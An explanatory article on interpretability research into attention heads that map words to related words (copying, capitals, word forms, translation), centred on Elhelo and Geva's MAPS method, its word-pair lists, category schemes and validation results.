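# Relation types in attention heads: copying, factual knowledge, word forms, word meaning and translation

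## Attention heads and relations between words

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. It takes information from one word in a text, transforms it and adds the result at another word. In some heads the transformation follows a rule that a person can recognise, such as turning a country into its capital. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched six language models for such heads. They tested 20 rules, which they call relations, and sorted them into four categories: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), knowledge (a country to its capital), linguistic (an adjective to its comparative) and translation (English to French or Spanish).

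### From text to numbers and back

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has about 50,000 vocabulary entries, and Meta's Llama-3.1 has about 130,000. GPT-2 splits the phrase "The capital of France is" into five tokens. The model starts from an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every vocabulary entry. After the model has processed these vectors, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at a position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction of the next token depends on the final vector at the last position, so the vector that starts out as "is" must become one that gives "Paris" a high score.

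Between the two matrices lies a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 80 in Llama-3.1 70B. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward sublayer). None of these components replaces the vector at a position. Each adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + outputs of all the heads + output of the MLP

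This running total is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only holds the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. What one component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

Researchers can study one head at a time because the heads' outputs are added together. Attention is usually described as joining the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and summing the results, so each head makes a separate contribution. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120.

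An MLP works on each position separately, so the MLPs at "is" have no access to the vector at "France". Only attention carries information from one position to another. For the model to answer "Paris" and not "Tokyo", some head has to move the country's identity, or something computed from it, to the last position.

### The two halves of a head

Elhage and colleagues split each head into two matrices with separate jobs. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and how strongly. The value-output matrix, W_VO, determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. (They write the second one as OV; the order of the letters depends only on whether one treats vectors as rows or columns.) Let X be a table with one row for each token's current vector. Leaving out bias terms, and the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones, the head computes

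A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Y = A X W_VO

where d is the length of the vectors and H the number of heads in the layer. Each row of A holds the attention weights of one token over the others, and they sum to one. Y is the head's output, one row per position, which goes into the residual stream.

When the row of A for "is" puts nearly all its weight on "France", the head's output at "is" will be close to the vector at "France" multiplied by W_VO. The query-key matrix produces that row but does not determine what the head writes. Depending on W_VO, the product might resemble "France" again, or "Paris", or "French", or nothing that has a name.

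Two heads in GPT-2 small attend to the same word, but only one of them maps it to a related word. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave the model 225 prompts of the type "As we all know, the capital of X is" and looked for the heads with the largest positive effect on the right answer. They found two, L9H8 and L10H0 (head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, counting from zero). Both attend from the last token mainly to the country and copy its name forward. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the country's vector by the value-output matrix of L9H8, correct capitals were among the five highest-scoring tokens. Some capitals still appeared when they used the country's embedding, before any layer had processed it. The matrix of L10H0 contains no such mapping. L9H8 is one of several contributors to the answer. Much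 of the remaining contribution comes from a later MLP, which shifts the residual stream towards "Paris" when the heads have copied "France" to the last token.

The split was worked out on toy models with one or two layers and no MLPs, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it to explain attention in full-sized models. It also warns against the common shortcut of inferring a head's function from its attention weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, point out that a token's contribution depends on its attention weight, the length of the vector that the value-output matrix makes from it, and how closely that vector's direction matches that of the total output. In Llama-3.1 8B, they found heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token of the text, even though that token added very little to the heads' output.

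This separation limits what a head can do. Once a head attends to a token with a given weight, what it writes depends only on the vector at that token, not on the token doing the attending. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by attending back to "keep". It must also raise the chances of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a similar effect with facts, in which "subject heads" attend to the subject of a question and extract some attribute of it even when the question concerns a different one. The limit is less strict in a deep model than in a toy one, because by the middle layers the vector at "France" may already contain information from the preceding words "capital of".

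### What it means to implement a relation

Elhelo and Geva define a relation as a rule that links a source word to a target word, and they represent the rule with a list of example pairs. The country-to-capital list includes (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and the synonym list includes (talk, speak) and (fast, quick). Relations can then be tested mechanically, but they are defined only by their lists. A head that mapped countries to their largest cities would do well on a list of capitals, and only pairs such as (Australia, Canberra), where the capital is not the largest city, would reveal the difference.

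A head implements a relation if, given the source word, its output raises the score of the target word. For example, a head that maps countries to capitals should raise the score of "Paris" when given "France". The increase must place the target near the top of the whole vocabulary, and must do so for a reasonable share of the word pairs. The relation score measures this share. Few heads get every pair right, so implementing a relation is a matter of degree, and the definition needs a cut-off. A head can meet the definition even if the model doesn't go on to say "Paris", since the head's output is only one of many terms that the model adds together.

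Vocabulary projection converts a vector inside the model into scores over tokens, which lets researchers say that an output "raises the score of Paris". The unembedding matrix normally does this for the final vector, but researchers can also apply it to the residual stream partway through the model, or to the output of a single head, and read off the tokens with the highest scores. When applied to the residual stream, this technique is called the "logit lens". Lv and colleagues used it to follow GPT-2 small through the capital prompts. At the last position, the name of the country became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital became more probable than the country at layer 10.

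Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea from vectors to weights. A value-output matrix maps one vector to another. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix on the input side and the unembedding matrix on the output side gives a table with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. A researcher can then look up the head's output scores for "France" without running the model.

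The projection assumes that vectors in the middle of a model encode information in roughly the same way as those at the end. Residual connections make this plausible, since every layer adds to the same running total, but the assumption does not always hold. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Elhelo and Geva found relations mostly in heads of the middle and upper layers, and they suspect that early layers may compute things that cannot be expressed in the output vocabulary. An early head with no recognisable relation may therefore be doing something useful that this method cannot show.

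### Three kinds of evidence

Reading the weights takes the least compute of the ways to look for relations. It is also the broadest, because it covers every token in the vocabulary and does not depend on a choice of prompts. But because of the split described above, the value-output matrix shows only what a head would write about France if it attended to France, not whether it ever does. Elhelo and Geva used this method to find 25 heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or map countries to capitals, or suppress such words, and that earlier studies had not reported. They acknowledge that these heads may play no part in the tasks those studies examined.

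The second kind of evidence comes from running the model and observing what a head writes. Elhelo and Geva used prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary, and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. The query-key half and the surrounding words can also affect this output. For the relation between a word and its last letter in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between weights and outputs was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Observation is also limited to the prompts someone has tried, and a head can write "Paris" without affecting the answer, because later components can cancel it. Lv and colleagues concluded that later MLPs erase some head outputs and amplify others.

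The simplest way to test whether a component causes a behaviour is ablation, which means removing the component's output, here by setting it to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Elhelo and Geva ablated the heads that scored highest for a relation and then gave the model prompts that require it, such as "The capital of France is". Removing any part of a model tends to do some damage, so they also tested the model with randomly chosen heads removed, and on a different task with the relation heads removed. A fall in accuracy on capitals is evidence for the role of the capital heads only to the extent that it exceeds the falls in both comparisons. If accuracy does not fall, the heads may still contribute to the task, since another head may compensate for their removal.

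Zeroing a head deletes everything it writes, including information unrelated to France. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run that differs only in the point of interest. To find heads that carry the identity of the country, Lv and colleagues replaced a head's output on one country's prompt with its average output over prompts about many countries. The average keeps what the prompts have in common but no longer identifies France. They found L9H8 and L10H0 by measuring how much this replacement lowered the score of "Paris".

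### Carrying out a relation and signalling one

"The capital of France is" and "The language of France is" mention the same country but need different completions. To complete both correctly, a model must link France to both Paris and French, and then select the one that fits the prompt.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching to separate the relation from the answer in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal took the vector at the last position of a prompt asking for the language of France and inserted it at the last position of a prompt asking for the capital of France. In the middle layers, this changed the answer to "French". The patch might have carried over the finished answer, so he repeated the test with a vector from a prompt asking for the language of Japan. At the layer where the effect peaked in each model, the output was still the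 language of the country in the receiving prompt ("French") in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, and the donor prompt's answer ("Japanese") in at most 11 per cent. The patched vector encoded the request for a language but not yet a particular country. The country-specific answer began to determine the output at the last position only 10 to 16 layers after the relation did. The experiment shows that a model can represent the choice of relation separately from the answer, but it does not identify the heads responsible, because Agarwal moved whole residual-stream vectors. The prompts were also limited to short fill-in-the-blank phrases.

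A prompt can show a relation through examples without naming it. In-context learning is when a model performs a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For instance, after "Egypt: Cairo, Japan: Tokyo, France:", a model can continue with "Paris" even though the word "capital" never appears.

A head that carries out the capital relation writes something different for each country, such as Paris for France and Cairo for Egypt. A head that only signals the relation could write much the same thing for every country, favouring no particular city, and leave the lookup to other components. *Summing Up the Facts* describes heads between these two types, which attend to the words naming the relation, as in "plays the sport of", and raise the scores of many sports at once. It calls them "relation heads", a term Elhelo and Geva use for heads that carry out a relation. The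 clearest examples of signalling a relation without carrying it out are function vectors, which researchers extract from a few heads on example prompts and which make a model perform the task when added while it processes a different prompt.

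## The four categories and the relations in them

The table below lists the 20 relations that Elhelo and Geva tested, with an example pair and the number of pairs for each. The numbers vary because Elhelo and Geva kept a pair only if both words were single tokens, and models split text into tokens differently. They used three vocabularies: those of Llama-3.1, Pythia (a family of open models from EleutherAI), and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, which share one set of numbers. A dash marks a relation that they dropped for that vocabulary because 30 pairs or fewer remained.

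| Category | Relation | Example pair | Llama-3.1 | Pythia | GPT-2 and Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Copying | (say, say) | 450 | 432 | 436 |
| Algorithmic | Name copying | (Walt, Walt) | 134 | 113 | 132 |
| Algorithmic | Word to first letter | (bend, b) | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Algorithmic | Word to last letter | (bend, d) | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Algorithmic | Year to following year | (1728, 1729) | – | 147 | 133 |
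| Knowledge | Country to capital | (Chile, Santiago) | 45 | 32 | 43 |
| Knowledge | Country to language | (Denmark, Danish) | 51 | 37 | 48 |
| Knowledge | Object to superclass | (tiger, animal) | 62 | 46 | 65 |
| Knowledge | Product to company | (Xbox, Microsoft) | 39 | – | 40 |
| Knowledge | Work to location | (chef, kitchen) | 48 | 34 | 45 |
| Linguistic | Adjective to comparative | (big, bigger) | 47 | 44 | 48 |
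| Linguistic | Adjective to superlative | (angry, angriest) | 39 | – | 41 |
| Linguistic | Noun to pronoun | (Anna, she) | 257 | 238 | 253 |
| Linguistic | Verb to past tense | (ask, asked) | 110 | 112 | 112 |
| Linguistic | Word to antonym | (love, hate) | 91 | 88 | 92 |
| Linguistic | Word to compound | (wall, wallpaper) | 38 | – | 36 |
| Linguistic | Word to homophone | (sea, see) | 103 | 88 | 91 |
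| Linguistic | Word to synonym | (vague, obscure) | 154 | 142 | 154 |
| Translation | English to French | (cat, chat) | 32 | – | – |
| Translation | English to Spanish | (cat, gato) | 34 | – | – |

### Gathering the word pairs

Elhelo and Geva took the capitals and languages from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. For copying, they drew 500 strings at random from the 10,000 most frequent entries in a word list compiled from Google Books. A short Python program produced the years.

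Nine of the lists came from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a linear formula can reproduce how a model gets from a subject to its attribute. Elhelo and Geva used ChatGPT to extend seven of these lists. They changed the other two, which cover first and last letters, only by putting the letters in lower case. The remaining lists (names, pronouns, compounds, homophones, synonyms and translations) came from ChatGPT.

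They checked ChatGPT's pairs by hand. For synonyms, antonyms and homophones they also used NLTK, a standard toolkit for language processing, and for translations they used Google Translate. In the seven extended lists, they removed pairs whose source word already appeared as the source of another pair.

Giving each word one correct answer suits capitals and past tenses, but it works less well for word meaning. A tiger is an animal, a cat and a predator. The Bigger Analogy Test Set, an older collection of word pairs, allows several correct answers. *ANALOGICAL* (2023) reports that its entry for "afraid" accepts "terrified", "horrified", "scared" and several other words. In Elhelo and Geva's scoring, a head that maps "vague" to "unclear" gets no credit for the pair (vague, obscure) unless "obscure" is also among its highest-scoring tokens. Scores for synonyms, superclasses and compounds may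 therefore understate what a head does.

Lists with few different answers have the opposite problem. The pronoun list has over 200 pairs, but its answers are a few words such as "he", "she", "it" and "they". A head that raised all the pronouns for every input would score highly without distinguishing "Anna" from "table".

### What the single-token rule removes

Both words in a pair must be single tokens, because a word that takes two tokens has no row of its own in the table of scores computed from a head's weights. Elhelo and Geva put a space before each word, as in running text, because this gave them more single-token words. They then removed every pair in which either word still took more than one token.

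Filtering removed few entries from the lists of ordinary words. Hernandez and colleagues had 241 words in their first-letter list, and 237 or 238 of them remain. Lists of proper names shrank far more. The original list of products and companies had 522 entries, but after additions from ChatGPT and filtering, Elhelo and Geva had 39 pairs for Llama-3.1, 40 for GPT-2 and too few for Pythia. For capitals, their list has between 32 and 45 countries, while the one in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 197. Todd, Li and colleagues could use names of any length because they scored only the first token of the answer.

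The remaining countries tend to be well known, with well-known capitals, because tokenizers usually give single tokens to strings that are common in text. A head could score highly on these and still fail on most of the world's smaller states. Elhelo and Geva partly addressed this concern by repeating one of their experiments with longer source words for 11 relations. The results were broadly similar, but the target words were still single tokens.

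The rule also determined which relations could be tested on each model. Llama-3.1's larger vocabulary includes common foreign words such as "amour" and "amor", and GPT-2's has far fewer. Translation could therefore be tested only on Llama-3.1, and even there the two lists barely passed the minimum, with 32 and 34 pairs.

Years could be tested on every model except Llama-3.1, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so a year like 1728 is never one token. Hernandez and colleagues had a similar problem with an earlier LLaMA model that splits years into digits, and they left out presidents' birth and election years for that model.

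As a result, no model was tested on all 20 relations. The Llama-3.1 models were tested on 19, GPT-2 xl and Phi-2 on 18, and the Pythia models on 15. The absence of translation heads in Pythia's results is not evidence that Pythia has none.

List size also affects how much evidence supports a classification. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it succeeds on at least 15 per cent of the pairs, which is five out of 32 for English to French and 39 out of 257 for nouns and pronouns on Llama-3.1. A single pair can therefore change whether a head is classified as translating English to French, and a different choice of 32 common words might give a different set of heads.

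### Where the categories come from

Researchers were sorting relations between words before large language models existed. Their test material was the word embedding, a single fixed vector for each word. In a word-analogy test, the researcher gives a pair such as (France, Paris) and a new word, such as "Italy", and asks for the word that completes the second pair. The usual method is to compute

vector("Paris") − vector("France") + vector("Italy")

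and to pick the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, excluding the three words already given. If the embedding represents "capital of" as a consistent shift, the answer is "Rome".

Mikolov and colleagues at Google released the best-known early set of such questions in 2013. *Intrinsic analysis for dual word embedding space models* (2020) counts 19,544 questions in the set, 8,869 semantic and 10,675 morphological (about the forms of words). Capitals belong to the semantic group and plurals to the morphological one. According to *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), the set covered too few kinds of relation, so Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set in 2016.

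The Bigger Analogy Test Set has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, in four groups of ten. *pair2vec* (2018) gives an example from each group:

- Inflectional morphology: (bird, birds).
- Derivational morphology: (oblige, obligation).
- Lexicographic semantics: (cheap, expensive).
- Encyclopedic semantics: (Einstein, physicist).

Inflection changes a word's grammatical form but keeps its core meaning, while derivation makes a new word by a regular rule, as *Solving morphological analogies* (2023) explains with "aware" and "unaware". Lexicographic semantics covers relations of meaning that a dictionary or thesaurus would record, and encyclopedic semantics covers facts about the world.

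This scheme has no equivalent of the "algorithmic" or "translation" categories. Both appear in research on in-context learning, where a task can be any rule that a few examples can demonstrate. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used 18 tasks in four categories: algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual knowledge. Their algorithmic tasks included giving the next letter of the alphabet, picking the first or last item of a list, and changing a letter to upper case. Their linguistic tasks already covered both grammar, such as plurals and gerunds, and meaning, such as antonyms. Their translation tasks went from French and Spanish into English, whereas Elhelo and Geva's lists go from English into those languages.

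The two schemes differ only in the wording of one label, and Mor Geva is an author of both papers. The later categories probably come from the earlier ones, although Elhelo and Geva give no source for theirs and do not cite the 2023 paper. Hendel and colleagues introduced the categories to show that their tasks were diverse, and did not argue that a model treats the four kinds of task differently.

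*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) notes that Todd and colleagues independently discovered much the same phenomenon. They sorted their tasks differently, calling a task extractive if the answer is somewhere in the prompt, as when the model must pick the one fruit from a list of animals, and abstractive if the model has to produce something the prompt does not contain. This division is important to Todd and colleagues, but it hardly separates Elhelo and Geva's relations, because capitals, past tenses, antonyms and translations are all abstractive. Only copying and name copying, where the answer is the source word itself, would clearly be extractive.

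Hernandez and colleagues grouped their 47 relations differently, into 26 factual, eight commonsense, six linguistic and seven that they call bias, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Elhelo and Geva borrowed nine of these lists. They moved first and last letters from linguistic to algorithmic, moved superclasses and workplaces from commonsense to knowledge, and kept the other five in equivalent categories.

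### Relations that could belong elsewhere

The three schemes agree on clear cases such as capitals and comparatives, and disagree on several others.

| Relation | Elhelo and Geva | Hernandez and colleagues | Bigger Analogy Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Knowledge | Factual | Encyclopedic semantics |
| Work to location | Knowledge | Commonsense | – |
| Object to superclass | Knowledge | Commonsense | Lexicographic semantics |
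| Word to antonym | Linguistic | Linguistic | Lexicographic semantics |
| Adjective to comparative | Linguistic | Linguistic | Inflectional morphology |
| Word to first letter | Algorithmic | Linguistic | – |

The linguistic category is the broadest of Elhelo and Geva's four. It includes morphology (big, bigger), meaning (love, hate), sound (sea, see) and reference (Anna, she). These relations all concern words rather than the things words stand for. A model may not handle them alike, even though grouping them this way is reasonable for describing a language.

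Results from word analogies suggest that lexicographic relations, such as the antonyms (cheap, expensive), may not belong with word forms. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) tested embeddings from several models on the Bigger Analogy Test Set. With the vector arithmetic described above, OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings got 76 per cent of inflections and 68 per cent of derivations right, but only 12 per cent of encyclopedic relations and 10 per cent of lexicographic ones. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 23, 27, 6 and 2 per cent. In both models, accuracy on lexicographic relations was close to that on encyclopedic ones and far below that on word forms. A grouping based on these results would put antonyms and synonyms with factual relations such as capitals, and leave only morphology as "linguistic".

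The pattern depends partly on the measure. When the same study used a method that trains a classifier to recognise the right type of answer, Llama 2's accuracy on encyclopedic relations rose to 18 per cent, above its 15 per cent for inflection. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) gives a reason to distrust such high scores. An embedding can do well on encyclopedic relations because words of one type lie close together, even when it does not consistently pair each source with its own target. On a score that tests the pairing itself, derivation came between inflection and the two groups of semantic relations, both of which scored low.

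A similar division between form and meaning appears inside a full language model. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) applied the Bigger Analogy Test Set to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and found that multiplication by a matrix approximates many morphological relations well, while semantic and encyclopedic relations generally gain more from an added constant vector. None of this work measured attention heads, so it can't settle how heads should be grouped, but it does give a reason to examine the linguistic relations separately. A single total for "linguistic heads" would hide large differences between them. In Phi-2, for example, Elhelo and Geva found 47 heads for comparatives, 15 for antonyms and none for homophones.

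The three schemes each classify the superclass relation differently. The Bigger Analogy Test Set treats pairs such as tiger and animal as lexical, because a dictionary defines a tiger as an animal. But it is also a fact about carp that they are fish. The argument for classifying the relation as "knowledge" is that the answer cannot be worked out from the form of the word or from grammar. However, this is also true of antonyms, which Elhelo and Geva count as linguistic.

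Some pairs fit a different category from their relation, even where the relation as a whole seems well placed. The workplace list includes both (farmer, farm) and (chef, kitchen), and a head that only removed the ending "-er" would get the farmer right and the chef wrong. In the language list, "Laos" and "Lao" are nearly the same string, so a head could get that pair right by near-copying. The pronoun list combines a rule of grammar, in (viewers, they), with an association between a name and a gender, in (Anna, she). Hernandez and colleagues put a relation between names and gender under bias. The relation score does not show which of these abilities a head has.

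Elhelo and Geva themselves used different labels elsewhere in the same paper. In one experiment they did not start from lists of pairs but looked at the strongest mappings in each head, and asked five graduate students to judge the patterns. The students could choose from four labels:

- Semantic: associations of meaning that may require knowledge, such as a country and its capital or language.
- Language: relations that require knowledge of syntax or vocabulary, such as a noun and its pronoun.
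- General: functions that apply to many kinds of string, such as repeating a string or giving the next number.
- Unnatural: mappings with no function that a person can recognise.

The "general" label covers much of the main experiment's algorithmic category, but the two don't match exactly. The instructions give mapping a word to a prefix as an example of "language", so mapping a word to its first letter, a one-letter prefix, could also count as "language". Translation has no label of its own.

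Elhelo and Geva chose the categories and relations themselves, and then assigned a head to a category if it implemented at least one of the category's relations or suppressed the target words of one. A researcher could instead derive categories from the model by scoring every head on all the relations and grouping the relations that tend to occur in the same heads, but Elhelo and Geva did not report such an analysis. The nearest thing to independent support comes from Hendel and colleagues, who found that in LLaMA 7B the vectors representing tasks of the same category lay near one another. But those vectors represent which task the model should perform, not what a head's weights do. They might also be close simply because tasks within a category often share a type of answer, as French to English and Spanish to English both end in English words.

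The assignment rule also favours categories with more relations. On Llama-3.1, a head could qualify as linguistic through eight relations, as a knowledge head through five, as algorithmic through four and as a translation head through two. Pythia was tested on six linguistic relations, four knowledge relations, five algorithmic relations and no translation relations. A larger share of linguistic heads in one model may therefore reflect the larger number of linguistic relations, and adding ten more translation relations could change the proportions even if the model stayed the same.

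## Reading a relation from a head's weights

Elhelo and Geva presented their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. For a given head and a list of word pairs, MAPS calculates the share of pairs for which the head would promote the target word if it attended to the source word.

### A score for every pair of tokens

MAPS starts from a table of scores for every pair of tokens. With E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix, the table is

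M = E W_VO U

and its entry for a source token s and a target token t is

M(s, t) = e_s W_VO u_t

where e_s is the row of E for s, and u_t is the column of U for t. For the pair (Chile, Santiago), the calculation starts from the vector for "Chile", applies the head's transformation as if the head attended to nothing else, and measures how much the result raises the score of "Santiago". The row of M for "Chile" contains the same measurement for every possible target. In a head that copies, the highest scores lie on the diagonal, where source and target are the same token.

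Some earlier versions of this calculation used the embedding matrix on both sides. This makes no difference for GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Pythia uses two different matrices, and for such models Elhage and colleagues recommended U on the output side, because U produces the scores from which the model predicts.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, according to Elhage and colleagues. Llama-3.1's vocabulary would give about 17 billion. But testing a relation requires only the rows for its source words. For capitals in Pythia, that means multiplying 32 vectors by W_VO and then by U. Elhelo and Geva ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, except those on Llama-3.1 70B, which needed machines with eight.

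M describes only the direct route from the head to the final scores. This is a particular weakness for heads in early layers, because their output passes through nearly the whole model before the unembedding. Elhelo and Geva suggest adding a learned linear map that would translate early vectors into the form vectors have at the end of the model, but they did not try it.

### Why the first MLP comes into it

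The vector e_s is the raw embedding of "Chile", and only the heads in the first layer receive it in that form. Later heads receive it after the first layer has added the outputs of its heads and its MLP. The heads' outputs depend on the surrounding text, but the MLP works on each position separately, so a researcher can estimate its contribution for every token in the vocabulary without a prompt.

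Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, built this step into the formula. They were looking for heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and replaced the embedding with the first MLP's output:

M = MLP₀(E) W_VO U

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) call this output the model's "effective embedding" and use it to study one head in GPT-2 small in detail.

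Elhelo and Geva also pass the embeddings through the first MLP, after the normalisation step that puts them on the scale the MLP normally receives. They keep the raw embeddings for heads in the first layer, which run before the first MLP, and for every head in Llama-3.1 70B, where doing so gave better results. They do not specify which results improved or explain why the largest model should differ. The relation scores for Llama-3.1 8B and 70B therefore come from slightly different calculations, which complicates comparisons between the two.

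Even with the MLP, MAPS only approximates the head's input. A head in layer 20 receives a vector that 20 layers have added to, and MAPS includes at most one component from one of those layers.

### The relation score

For each source word, MAPS sorts the tokens in its row of M by score and keeps the top k. If the target word is among them, the pair counts as a hit. The relation score is the number of hits divided by the number of pairs:

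φ_R(M) = (1 / |D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ topk(m_s)]

Here D_R is the list of pairs for the relation R, m_s is the row of M for the source s, and the sum runs over all pairs (s, t) in the list. The bracketed term is 1 if the target t is in the top k and 0 otherwise.

Ranks within a row, unlike raw scores, do not depend on the length of the source token's embedding vector. A longer vector scales up every score in its row, which would distort a comparison between rows but does not change the order within one row. Ranks still depend on the lengths of the target vectors, so a token with a long unembedding vector can reach the top of many rows.

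Elhage and colleagues had already suggested measuring copying by how often a token is among the k tokens whose scores it raises most. The relation score extends this from the diagonal of the table to any list of pairs. Gould and colleagues instead counted a hit if "Tuesday" had a higher score than every other day of the week, regardless of how the days ranked against the rest of the vocabulary, and they required a successor head to pass this test for more than half of its tokens. MAPS is stricter about "Tuesday" in one respect, because unrelated words can push it out of the top k, but it requires a head to succeed on a much smaller share of pairs.

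The value of k depends on the model and the relation:

| Models | Copying and name copying | All other relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1 | 3 | 25 |

Low cut-offs ensure that a hit means the head strongly promotes the target. The cut-offs are higher for Llama-3.1 because its larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same concept. Elhelo and Geva list five GPT-2 tokens for "water", mostly variants in capitalisation and spacing, and 13 for Llama-3.1, including the German "Wasser" and the Spanish "agua". A Llama-3.1 head that strongly promotes water could therefore fill its top ten with other tokens for water and miss the exact target token. As a share of the vocabulary, the two cut-offs are almost the same, at 0.020 per cent (10 out of 50,000) and 0.019 per cent (25 out of 130,000).

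Elhelo and Geva chose a stricter test for copying, with k = 1. A head that ranks "Say" first and "say" second gets no credit for "say". This makes a score of 0.3 harder to reach for copying than for capitals, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Some heads lower the score of the related word instead of raising it. To find these suppression heads, MAPS takes the k tokens with the lowest scores in the row m_s, which are the top k of −m_s. If "Santiago" is among the ten lowest-scoring tokens for "Chile", the pair counts as a hit for suppressing capitals. The pairs, the values of k and the threshold stay the same.

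### What it takes to pass

On Pythia's list of 32 capitals, a head needs at least five hits (15.6 per cent) to pass the 15 per cent threshold, since four is only 12.5 per cent.

Five out of 32 is far more than chance would give. If a head's top ten were a random draw from about 50,000 tokens, it would contain a given capital 0.02 per cent of the time. Over 32 countries, the expected number of hits would be 0.006, and the probability of five or more would be less than one in ten trillion.

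This calculation overstates the method's reliability because real rows are not random draws. Related words tend to have similar vectors, so a matrix with no particular function might still rank city names highly for country names. To test this, Elhelo and Geva replaced each trained head's W_VO with a random matrix of the same shape. They drew the entries from a normal distribution with the average mean and standard deviation of the real matrices in that layer. They ran the same analysis on these random matrices, using the original embeddings.

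In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Similarity between embeddings alone therefore does not explain the results. Elhelo and Geva note that the same test would have justified a lower threshold, but they chose 15 per cent so that a head must cover a substantial part of the list. The scores they found for each relation are spread over a wide range, with no natural gap at 15 per cent, so heads just above and just below the threshold may differ very little.

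The comparison with random matrices does not rule out a head that promotes the same few capitals for every country. On Pythia's list, a head whose top ten was always the same ten capitals would get 10 of 32 pairs, or 31 per cent, without linking any country to its own capital. Elhelo and Geva do not report a test for this, such as shuffling the list so that Chile goes with Cairo and comparing the scores. The test is unnecessary for the best Pythia heads, because the highest score for capitals in each model is 97 per cent, or 31 of 32 pairs, which no fixed top ten could reach. In Llama-3.1 8B, where k is 25 and the list has 45 countries, a fixed set of capitals could score up to 56 per cent. The best head scores 49 per cent, so its score alone doesn't prove that it pairs countries with their own capitals.

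### Comparing the weights with a running model

The relation score is a prediction about what a head will write. Elhelo and Geva tested it by putting each source word into four short templates and recording the heads' outputs:

- "This is a document about ⟨s⟩"
- "No ⟨s⟩ means no"
- "The story of ⟨s⟩ contains"
- "When I think about ⟨s⟩ I think about"

They did not use the source word alone, because models often direct a large share of attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and counted hits with the same k as before. This gives every head a second score, here called its output score, for each relation and template.

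They measured the output once with the head forced to attend only to the source word, as MAPS assumes, and once with the head free to attend to the rest of the prompt as usual. The table gives the correlation between relation scores and output scores across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, along with the highest relation score any head reached.

| Relation | Highest relation score | Correlation, attending only to the source word | Correlation, attending freely |
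|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to antonym | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Adjective to superlative | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Country to capital | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Word to homophone | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
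| English to Spanish | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Word to synonym | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word to compound | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Copying | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Country to language | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Object to superclass | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| English to French | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

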